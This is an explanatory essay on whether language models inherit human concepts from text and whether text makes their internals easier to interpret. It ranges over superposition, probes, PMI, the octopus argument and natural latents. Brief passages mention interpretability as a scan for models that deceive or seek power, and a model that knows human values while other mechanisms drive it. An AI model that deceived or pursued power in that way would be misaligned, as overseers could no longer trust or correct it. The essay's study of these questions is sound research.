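# Do language models inherit human abstractions, and is language an easier system to interpret?

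## What are the two claims, and what do their terms mean?

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People wrote most of the text these models learn from, so many researchers expect the models to pick up the concepts people write with, such as chairs, birds, the past tense and embarrassment. A concept (here also called an abstraction) is a summary that groups many particular cases and leaves out their differences. The inheritance claim is that training on human text gives models the concepts people use. It differs from natural abstraction, the hypothesis that many different minds would form the same concepts on their own because of how the world is built.

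The tractability claim, which often accompanies the first, holds that it is easier to understand what a network has learned from text than from pixels or other raw data. The usual reason is that the units of text already carry meaning, so a language model's inputs and outputs are readable, whatever happens in between. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* points out that vision transformers, a common design for image networks, have no comparable dictionary of units. Their inputs are patches of a picture, and a patch of grey pixels has no meaning that someone could look up.

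The inheritance claim is about what a network contains, and the tractability claim is about how hard that is to find out, so either could be true without the other. A model could have every concept in the English dictionary but store them in a tangle that made them hard to pick out. The founders of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran into something close to this when they turned from image networks to language in 2021. Its chief executive, Amodei (2025), recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that earlier work on images had found single neurons for cars and for wheels, and had traced how the car neuron drew on the wheel neurons. In language models, a few neurons were just as clear, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The concepts were apparently there, but training on text had not made them easy to see.

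Researchers can also work out a network's method when it differs from the one people use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) discusses a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers found that it used Fourier transforms, turning numbers into waves and combining the waves.

### From text to numbers

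Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token is the unit of text the model takes in and predicts, and it can be a word, part of a word or a character. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and next-token prediction is the task of assigning the highest possible probability to the token that actually comes next. Given "The penguin is a flightless", a good model assigns most of the probability to "bird".

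Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how a network is trained. The parameters, the billions or even trillions of numbers that describe the connections inside the network, start at random values. The network makes a prediction, and a separate algorithm nudges the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, without anyone writing in rules about a subject such as birds.

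Parameters stay fixed once training is over. Activations are the numbers that the network's internal units, its neurons, produce in response to a particular piece of text, so they change with the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. A representation is the pattern of activity that the network uses to encode an input.

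A feature is a component of a representation, often a direction in the space of activations, that responds to one recognisable property. If x is the list of activations and d is a direction of length one that the network uses for "bird", then the strength of "bird" is the projection x · d, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in their philosophical survey *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, caution against always reading that number as an amount. It may well be one for loudness, but being a bird is not a matter of degree, so the strength of "bird" is better understood as how strongly the input suggests a bird or makes birds relevant to the next word.

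The word "recognisable" in that definition needs care. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much to start this field, writes in an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), that defining a feature as a meaningful property of the input that people can put into words rules out features humans don't understand. That definition would also make the inheritance claim true by definition, since anything without a human meaning would not count as a feature. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, whatever they turn out to be. This is vaguer, but it leaves the question open, so "recognisable" should cover any regularity one can specify, whether or not there is a word for it.

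There are many more things to write about than there are neurons in a layer. Networks seem to get around this by superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example. Two neurons can hold five concepts if "dog" is the pair of activations (0.5, 0), "apple" is (1, 0.5), and so on around a pentagon. But if "dog" and "heart" are active together, the result may look like "apple". If two feature directions are 80 degrees apart, one of them at full strength also registers on the other at cos 80°, or about 0.17. A network can tolerate this overlap when the two features rarely appear in the same text, and spaces with many dimensions have room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Superposition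 makes networks harder to interpret, because one neuron may take part in dozens of unrelated features. Amodei attributes the tangle of 2021 to superposition.

### What interpretability tries to do

Interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms people can follow and test, what a network represents and how it gets from input to output. Researchers with access to a model can inspect every number in it and still not understand how it works. Olah compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the parameters correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its memory. The engineer has no variable names and must work out where each variable begins and ends before asking what it means.

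Researchers mainly use three kinds of tool to interpret language models. One is the probe, a small, separate classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the sentence is about a bird. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

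A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from those features and is penalised for using many at once. The penalty pushes each feature towards representing a single thing. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

In a causal intervention, researchers change something inside the network and observe the effect on its output. Millière and Buckner describe the standard version, activation patching. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and store the activations, then run it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information that the model uses. In a simpler intervention, steering,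 researchers turn a feature up or down by hand.

### Four strengths of the inheritance claim

"The model has the concept *bird*" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

1. The model uses the concept correctly in its answers. It classes penguins as birds and bats as mammals.
2. The model groups cases as people do. Its representations of robins and sparrows lie close together, with ostriches further off and bats outside.
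3. A separable internal part stands for "bird" and affects the output.
4. The model computes with the concept as people do. From "it is a bird" it gets to "it can probably fly", and it drops that conclusion on "it is a penguin", by steps that resemble a person's.

Correct use (strength 1) is the easiest to test and the easiest to read too much into. Millière and Buckner give the example of false-belief tests, which check whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well on them as nine-year-olds. Ullman then made minor changes to the tests that left the required inference in place, and performance dropped significantly. The tests may have been in the training data, or the model may have matched patterns that happen to go with right answers. Errors are also weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, since people who have the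 concept make mistakes too. But the kind of error may be informative. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract that was not peer-reviewed, holds that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

The importance of strength 1 depends partly on what one means by "understanding". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes accounts based only on abilities, for which good behaviour and test scores are enough, from accounts that also require suitable internal representations. The same machine can therefore meet the first standard without meeting the second.

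Grouping (strength 2) concerns a model's internal representations, not just its answers. Researchers usually study it with representational similarity analysis, which tests whether two systems represent the same pairs of items as similar. People rate how similar a robin is to a sparrow, a robin to a bat, and so on. Researchers then measure the distances between the model's representations for the same pairs and check how well those distances agree with the ratings. Good agreement reveals more than a probe can about the overall structure of a set of concepts, but the two systems could still work differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can have similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input. For example, one system might sort animals by feathers and beaks and another by which verbs tend to follow their names,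 and the resulting groups could be very similar. A human-like grouping also doesn't require any single part of the model to represent "bird", because the grouping could result from many smaller features for beaks, nests and eggs.

The requirements are stricter for a separable part (strength 3). Beckmann and Queloz first require sensitivity, meaning that the part responds to birds under any description and in any language, and specificity, meaning that it activates most strongly only for birds and not for flying things in general. The part must also affect what the model does, which researchers test by intervening on it. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, the model started to describe itself as the bridge. Millière and Buckner add a condition from the philosophy of representation, that it must be possible for the part to represent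 something incorrectly. If it activates for a bat, there has to be a sense in which that is a mistake, rather than evidence that the part stood for "winged animal" all along.

Strength 4 is the hardest to establish. It needs its own category because a network can produce correct sums by a method no person uses, as the clock-arithmetic network shows. It is also unclear whether "as people do" should include learning new concepts. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same correct map of six locations and the same procedure for finding routes, so they agree on every possible question about that map. When both receive reports on which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a new environment, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the first map could not have revealed this difference. Wu presents this as a point of logic,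 not a finding about any actual model, but it also applies to the concept of a bird. A model might classify every known animal and draw all the right inferences, and we still wouldn't know whether it could learn an unfamiliar category from labelled examples, as children do. So a claim that "the model learned the concept" should specify whether the model can only apply the concept or can also acquire new ones, and from what kind of input.

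### Two strengths of the tractability claim

The weaker version of the tractability claim is that researchers can more easily name what they find in a text model. The stronger version is that they can more easily explain the network correctly and completely. Most of the claim's intuitive appeal comes from the weaker version. For example, if a feature activates on "sparrow", "plumage" and "the nest in the gutter", researchers can label it immediately.

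A label is a guess about a part, though, and it may be wrong. Beckmann and Queloz note that the reliability of sparse autoencoders is disputed because people misinterpret features when they inspect them, some features are statistical artefacts, and others stop working on new data. Readable labels might even make such errors harder to notice. A complete account of the parts is even further off. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. It is also hard to explain how the parts work together. Quanta Magazine describes models that follow different procedures for slight variations of the same task, and models in which other components take over when researchers switch one off.

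Researchers disagree about whether the strong version is a sensible target. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind has given up complete understanding as its aim and now prefers work that it can test against concrete safety goals on today's models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim of fully understanding how networks work, and points to progress on simpler and more faithful accounts of their circuits, the chains of features that carry out a task. This dispute doesn't settle the tractability claim, which is a comparison, because text could be easier to interpret than pixels and still be too hard.

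### Why the answers matter

What people can do with a model depends on which versions of the claims hold. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that would show whether a model tends to deceive or to seek power. That requires the inheritance claim to hold at strength 3, at least for concepts like deception, because the scan needs to find a part of the model that does what its label suggests. People could then use that part to read what the model represents, compare that with what the model writes, and perhaps turn the part down. If only strength 1 held, they would have little besides the model's answers, which is a problem if they worry that those answers are false.

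Having a concept is also different from being motivated by it. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that human data makes human-like concepts more salient to a model. But it argues that this doesn't help much, because a model can know all about kindness while a complicated mix of other mechanisms drives its behavior. Joe Carlsmith is less pessimistic in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, but he agrees that the less human-like an AI's motivations are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a given case.

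## Why would predicting human text teach a model human concepts?

The distributional hypothesis, which linguists developed in the 1950s, gives part of an answer. Zellig Harris argued that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Someone who doesn't know the word "wren" but reads that wrens nest in hedges, lay eggs and sing at dawn can work out that a wren is a small bird.

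Counting turns the hypothesis into mathematics. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a word w and a neighbouring word c occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

PMI is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often. Here are invented counts for 60 pairs of neighbouring words, with the PMI (in base 2) in brackets.

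| | near "nest" | near "engine" | near "seen" | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 6 (0.85) | 1 (−1.74) | 3 (−0.15) | 10 |
| sparrow | 12 (0.85) | 2 (−1.74) | 6 (−0.15) | 20 |
| truck | 2 (−2.32) | 17 (0.77) | 11 (0.14) | 30 |
| total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

"Robin" and "nest" would appear together about 3.3 times by chance. They appear together 6 times, or 1.8 times as often, so their PMI is 0.85, the base-2 logarithm of 1.8. "Sparrow" is twice as common as "robin" but has the same PMI values, even though the two words never appear together in the table. Their rows share a pattern that is something like the category "small bird", without anyone having labeled it.

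Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word without ever building such a table. In its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, the program takes a real pair of neighbouring words, adds k fake pairs with randomly chosen neighbours, and adjusts the vectors so that real pairs score higher than fake ones. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed what this procedure converges to. If the vectors are long enough, the score of a pair, which is the product of its two vectors, ends up as

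w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

A pair turns up as a real example at the rate P(w, c) and as a fake at the rate k × P(w) × P(c). The best possible score for telling them apart is the logarithm of the ratio between those rates, which is the pair's PMI minus log k. So word2vec factorises the shifted PMI table, meaning that it rewrites the table as the product of two thinner ones. In the bird example, two numbers per word are enough because two of the three rows are the same. With a real vocabulary and a few hundred numbers per word, the fit is only approximate, and words with similar rows get similar vectors.

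That supports grouping (strength 2) for single words. But word2vec gives "bank" one vector whether the text is about rivers or money, and it learns only from which words appear near each other. A language model predicts from all the preceding text, so the argument also needs to cover properties of a whole passage, including ones that no single word expresses.

### What a hidden concept is worth

A language model's training loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. It is measured in bits, and lower is better.

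Suppose a story is set in winter or summer, with equal chance, and never names the season. At some point the next word is "snow" with probability 0.9 if it is winter and 0.1 if it is summer, and otherwise the word is "rain". Over many such stories "snow" comes up half the time, so a model that ignores the season can do no better than to give it a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit per such word. A model that has worked out the season pays

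−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

Keeping track of the season therefore lowers the average loss on this prediction by 0.531 bits. Even a rough idea of the season helps. If coats and early sunsets let the model infer the season with 80% confidence, it gives the likelier word a probability of 0.74, and its average loss is 0.827 bits, a reduction of 0.173. Training proceeds by small adjustments, and here each small improvement in guessing the season lowers the loss. The season also affects many other words, such as "skates", "sunburn" and "fireplace", so one internal variable for it can improve predictions throughout the text.

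How much a concept improves prediction depends on how often it changes what people write. If writers never treat two species of moss differently, learning to tell them apart won't reduce a model's loss. The argument also extends beyond human concepts to any variable that improves prediction, such as whether a document came from a bad scanner.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) applies this reasoning to writers. People write with beliefs and aims that a model never observes, and these affect the next word just as the season does. The paper's example is a text that begins by claiming there is evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who believes this would believe, even though the belief is false and very rare in the training data.

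To test the idea, Andreas invented an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten statements. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling who wrote them. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token then identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. When he set the network's starting state to its average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. So the network had encoded the type of author, which the text never states, and this encoding affected its output.

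Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, whose authors don't fall into three clean types. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at its highest or lowest value controlled the sentiment of the reviews that the network wrote. This is good evidence of a human concept arising from prediction alone, but the case is about as favourable as one could pick. A reviewer's attitude affects nearly every sentence of a review, so representing it makes the text much easier to predict. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of an author's state of mind. One of his counterexamples is a contradictory passage by a version of GPT-3, in which the narrator had never eaten grilled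 cheese before his mother died, but she always made it for him when he was a child.

### The loss does not fix the form

These arguments show that a good predictor has to carry certain information, but not how it will store it. For example, a model might need two yes-or-no concepts, A for "this passage is about a bird" and B for "this passage is in the past tense". One model could store A and B. Another could store A and "A xor B", which means "about a bird or in the past tense, but not both", a concept people have no use for. The second model still has the information about B, because B is yes exactly when its two stored values differ. Both models can therefore make the same predictions and have the same loss, but only the first has a part that stands for the past tense.

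Some xor concepts are natural. For example, if A is "southern hemisphere" and B is "January rather than July", then A xor B is "winter". People have words for hemisphere, month and season, and a model that stores the hemisphere and the month has the same information as one that stores the hemisphere and the season. Logic alone doesn't determine which pair is more convenient, because that depends on what the model uses them for.

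Even if a model has the information, we need a further assumption about the network to conclude that it has the concept in a form people would recognise. People usually assume linear readout, sparsity or simplicity.

The last step of a language model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final representation with that token's vector, so it can only compute weighted sums. Suppose B is past tense, and the model has stored A and X = A xor B as zeros and ones. Then B = A + X − 2AX, and a weighted sum can't supply the product AX. The network would have to compute B earlier, so there is some pressure to represent past tense directly by the final layer. That pressure is weaker in earlier layers, where more computation is still to come. It also doesn't rule out storing A + B and A − B, since weighted sums of these recover both concepts.

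Assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active in any one text, removes some of the remaining freedom if the concepts are rare. Suppose A and B each hold in one text in a hundred, independently. A model that stores them separately has 0.02 active features per text on average. Storing A and A xor B raises the average to 0.0298, and storing A + B and A − B raises it to 0.0397. For common concepts, the advantage can disappear. If A and B each hold in half of all texts, still independently, then A xor B also holds in half, so storing A and A xor B gives the same average as storing A and B.

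Simplicity is the vaguest of these. A network has a limited number of parameters, and an xor code takes an extra step whenever the network needs B, so training may settle on representing B directly. I think this is a weak reason to expect human concepts, because what is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. For example, the network that did clock arithmetic used Fourier transforms, which most people would not find simple.

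Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to replace such hunches with a theorem. They define a concept as a hidden variable with a few possible values, such as tense or sentiment, and assume that a set of these variables, z₁ to z_ℓ, generates both the text so far, x, and the next token. They then show that a model that predicts the next token optimally will have a final representation f(x) of roughly this form:

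f(x) ≈ M [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

Here p(z₁ | x) is the probability of each value of the first concept given the text, M is a fixed table of weights, and b is a constant. In words, the representation is a weighted sum of how strongly the text supports each value of each concept. If that is right, it explains why linear probes work as well as they do.

The theorem has three conditions. The vectors for the tokens in the vocabulary must vary in as many independent directions as the representation has dimensions, which seems harmless. The text so far must leave almost no doubt about the value of any concept, which is not true of the first few words of nearly any text. And the probabilities of the concepts must be nearly the same whichever token comes next. Liu and colleagues defend this last condition by arguing that a token usually bears on only a few concepts, but a single concept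 whose probability changes substantially is enough to violate it. In the season example, the probability of winter is 0.9 if the next token is "snow" and 0.1 if it is "rain", a difference of 0.8, while the theorem requires a difference close to zero.

The theorem doesn't solve the xor problem either. Its conditions apply to the concepts jointly, so if they hold for A and B, they also hold for A and A xor B. The theorem's concepts are human by definition. Even if the formula holds, there are many ways to separate f(x) into individual concepts, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions, so Liu and colleagues add a sparsity assumption to choose among them.

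Their method works somewhat better than ordinary sparse autoencoders on small models (up to 2.8 billion parameters). The features it found had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 with supervised estimates for 27 pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the autoencoders. It also often scored higher on 113 classification tasks with few training examples, but the differences were not statistically significant.

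### Why the concepts might be people's

So if a model learns human concepts rather than others, the reason must lie mostly in the data. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) make the strongest case for this. They argue that a vocabulary stores abstractions that earlier speakers discovered, and that learning these abstractions is much easier than reinventing them. Their main example is number words. Very few people could invent words for exact quantities, but almost everyone learns them once they exist, and people who lack them struggle to represent exact numbers even when they live in a numerate culture.

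This helps with the xor problem. English has the word "bird" and the ending "-ed", but no word for passages that are about a bird or in the past tense but not both. A model has to predict "bird" and "-ed" as separate tokens, through a last step that can only add, which favours representing the two concepts separately. This helps most with concepts that have their own words or endings, and less with those that writers use without naming.

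Most of the evidence Lupyan and colleagues offer is about people. For instance, people learn named categories more easily than unnamed ones, and those who lose language after a stroke can have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Lupyan and colleagues also report that adding language to networks trained on images greatly improves the networks' match with human visual representations. They say the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, and they predict that the latter would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other minds. This is still a prediction, and there are signs that large networks converge on similar representations even without text.

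Sergey Levine's 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* gives a different reason to expect human concepts. Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley, asks why a simple algorithm trained on text acquires abilities that resemble those of a mind. One possibility is that the algorithm resembles the one people use to learn. His alternative is that people learned about the world and wrote down the results, and language models reconstruct human mental representations from that writing without learning the way people do. He calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains".

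Levine thinks this explains why models that predict video had not produced the same results as models that predict text. A video shows the world but not how people think about it, so the network has to find the useful abstractions by itself. The contrast surprised people in the field, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who had worked on video prediction for at least ten years. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun (2026) recalls his surprise that a simple form of prediction works so well for text. But the contrast is weak evidence for Levine's explanation, because video also contains a lot of unpredictable detail, such as the exact movement of leaves, and that alone might explain the difference.

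If Levine is right, models should be better at applying concepts that people have written about than at forming new ones. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reviews research on language and reasoning and finds that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. This fits Levine's view, but a model with a poor version of the human learning algorithm would presumably be inefficient too.

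The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality and say that language models, like the prisoners in Plato's cave, have learned to describe the shadows without seeing the objects. Lupyan and colleagues agree that language compresses, but they consider this the main advantage because the compression keeps the distinctions that people found worth keeping. These views can both be right, since a model of the compressed version would have people's categories but miss much of what people know about the things in them.

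### The octopus and the coconut

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words correctly, though it has never seen anything they talk about. Its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it pick out a coconut from a set of objects, and neither would the other words it associates with coconuts, since it doesn't know what those refer to either.

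Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus argument assumes that a word gets its meaning from reference, its link to things in the world. Many meaningful words have no such link. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even for ordinary objects, reference seems to be secondary. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small piece of paper, but they would also accept a stamp made of glass, a stamp the size of a house for very large parcels, or a barcode. In each case, someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to get it delivered. Conceptual role theory holds that the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to concepts like "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and text is full of such relations.

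A model might be able to recover the relations between thoughts from text alone. Piantadosi and Hill point out that text carries traces of these relations because they helped to produce it, just as the moon's movements carry traces of gravity. They also cite theorems about dynamical systems. When several quantities in a system influence one another, a record of just one of them over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system. Text could be a similar partial record of thought. Piantadosi and Hill offer this as a reason to distrust intuitions about what text can't reveal. It doesn't establish that text reveals the relations between thoughts, because nobody has shown that thought and text meet the conditions of those theorems.

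They also concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what coconuts look like, and that models trained on images as well as text match human judgements better than models trained on text alone. The measured gaps are mostly in concepts tied to the senses. But they cite work in which a few examples connecting words to the world were enough for a model to line up the rest of its structure, so an octopus that had seen a few of the objects might be able to identify a coconut.

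Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a form of words and the speaker's communicative intent, though the coconut example tends to obscure the role of intent. An objection about reference therefore doesn't fully answer them. Andreas's experiments are relevant to intent because they show networks inferring something about what an author meant to convey and using it. The experiments don't settle whether that counts as grasping an intention or only as predicting its effects.

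*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a further reply, by Mandelkern and Linzen.

People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because their community has a history of using the name, and a model trained on that community's writing might inherit reference in much the same way. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that models get around the problem of grounding, of connecting words to perception and action, without solving it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

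This dispute has limited bearing on whether models inherit human concepts. A model could use "coconut" correctly, group coconuts with other fruit and have a separable part for them, and Bender and Koller could still deny that it knows what the word means. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) leaves the world out of its account and treats language as a self-contained universe of texts, in which meaning can nearly always be inferred from how the texts relate to each other. If so, those relations would be enough for a model to learn human categories, but they would give little reason to think that its concepts track the things themselves.

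### Predicting people without thinking like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a different objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting human text is a different task from being a human who writes it, and a harder one. For example, the internet probably contains a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A person can easily write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and would have to factorise it. Similarly, a scientist reports the results of an experiment after running it, but the model has to predict them before seeing them.

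A model's task differs most clearly from a person's when the person makes a mistake in conversation, because the model has to predict that mistake. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to play them with the right errors, without necessarily being error-prone herself. He concludes that because the model's task is different from the human one and harder, it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking the way humans do.

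A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* calls the comparison of difficulty a type error. Human brains also try to predict their input, and predicting the signals that reach the eye perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Neither people nor models come close to perfection, so the differences between them must come from their data, their design and the limits they work under. Yudkowsky answers that he only meant to rebut the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point. People predict sense data in the same sense that language models predict tokens, and it would be odd to conclude that a person doing algebra is just guessing the next sensation.

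The narrower claim still holds after these replies, but it doesn't imply the stronger conclusion about how models think. A harder task allows for methods that people don't use, but it doesn't show that a trained model uses them. Another commenter notes that the factoring example describes a perfect predictor, and that a real model can get a low loss without being one.

The actress example shows where the inheritance claim is weakest. To predict that someone will call a whale a fish, she needs that person's concept of a fish, but she can also have a better one of her own. Similarly, a model may represent human concepts very accurately as facts about authors while using something else for part of its own computation. This casts doubt on the fourth strength of the claim, that the model computes with concepts as people do, but not on the first three. Lappin's review gives another reason for doubt,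 since it finds that models tend to handle linguistic content differently from people even when they perform impressively.

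## Would models reach the same concepts without human text?

A language model may have learned its concept of a bird from people's writing. A rival explanation is that models and people share concepts because they learned from the same world, and text is just one way of learning about it. Feathers, beaks and eggs go together whether or not anyone writes about them, so a learner that had never read a word might also come to group birds together.

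If models' concepts match human ones because the models learn from human text, a model trained mostly on something else could end up with quite different concepts. If the match comes from the world instead, it should persist when the training data change, provided the new data are about the same things.

### The gas in the box

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) illustrates natural abstraction in *The Plan* with the example of a gas. The molecules in a box keep colliding, and every collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision multiplies it tenfold, an error of one part in 10²⁴ grows as large as the velocity itself within 24 collisions, which take a few billionths of a second in ordinary air. After that, the best available prediction depends only on quantities that collisions don't change, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the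 volume of the box. This is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as it is for a person, because it follows from how the gas behaves.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that much of the world resembles the gas, in that a few summaries of a thing contain all the information about it that matters at a distance. The hypothesis doesn't require everyone to have the same concepts already. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they should form one soon after they see it.

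A physicist's description of a gas depends partly on choices. Calculating the entropy, for example, requires dividing the possible arrangements of molecules into cells, and classical physics doesn't dictate their size. But the total energy is the same whatever cells one chooses, so this objection applies more to entropy than to Wentworth's three quantities. A more serious worry is that few things can be summarized as simply as a gas. Nobody has shown that chaos erases all information about a chair, or a friendship, except for a short list of numbers.

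### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that we don't observe directly but that helps explain what we do observe, like the season in a story that never names it. For two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant regions of the gas, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: an observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

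The temperature of the gas meets both conditions, at least approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and someone who knows that reading can learn nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

A bent coin shows why both conditions are needed. Someone flips it a thousand times and records the results in two batches of 500. The coin's bias is a natural latent, since we can estimate it fairly accurately from either batch and nothing else connects the batches. "The bias and the result of the first flip" also mediates between the batches, but we can't learn the result of the first flip from the second batch. "Whether the coin favours heads" is usually clear from either batch, but it doesn't mediate, because if we know only that the coin favours heads, seeing 450 heads in one batch should still raise our estimate of the number of heads in the other.

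These conditions lead to a theorem about translation. Suppose a person and a machine make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, H for the person and M for the machine. If H is redundant and M mediates, then H can be worked out from M. Because H is redundant, the person can calculate it as f(X₁) or as g(X₂), and the answers always agree. Because M mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent for any fixed value of M, and so are f(X₁) and g(X₂). Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so H has just one possible value for each value of M. If both latents meet both conditions, the same argument with H and M swapped shows that each determines the other.

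*Natural Latents* (2025) shows that the conditions are both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a translation exists in principle. The person and the machine would each still have to find out which parts of the world the other's words refer to.

*Natural Latents* gives two reasons to expect real learners to use natural latents, though it offers them as intuitions and not as part of the theorem. A natural latent is the smallest mediating variable, so it suits a system that can pass on only a limited amount of information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that must work when some of its inputs are missing.

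The theorem also doesn't solve the xor problem. If two models store the same information in different forms, each model's variables can be computed from the other's, so a theorem about which latents determine each other can't be used to single out one form. Wentworth himself acknowledges that natural latents can be used to learn a lot about what information has to travel, but much less about how to represent it. A partial remedy is to look for components of a summary that are natural latents of smaller pieces of the system, which can split the description of a circuit into separate wires and transistors.

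The theory still has other gaps as of Wentworth's 2025 update. It may identify which variables belong in a law, such as energy and volume, but it reveals little about the law that relates them. It also doesn't explain how to fill in realistic detail from a summary, or how patterns in the world end up inside a trained network. Wentworth considers this last question the less understood half of the problem and would ideally study it in networks trained on images or video.

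He also wants to know why nearly all technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, have the same basic format. A commenter on *The Plan* suggests it is because people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, since it would need a vast number of arrows and no one could follow it. If the commenter is right, some abstractions seem natural only to minds with the same limits as ours.

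### Comparing pictures with captions

Most experiments on this question follow *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they get larger and more capable. They too compare training data to the shadows in Plato's cave, but they think models are increasingly recovering what casts the shadows.

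Part of their argument extends the word2vec result beyond words. In an idealised world, a network that learns to tell real pairs of neighbouring observations from random ones gives any two observations a similarity equal to their PMI plus a constant. So if robins and nests appear together as often, relative to chance, in photographs as in sentences, networks trained separately on photographs and sentences should give the pair the same similarity, apart from the constant.

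This requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data don't meet this condition. It is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech" or to put a total solar eclipse into words. Writers also leave out what everyone knows, so text probably mentions that grass is green less often than photographs show it.

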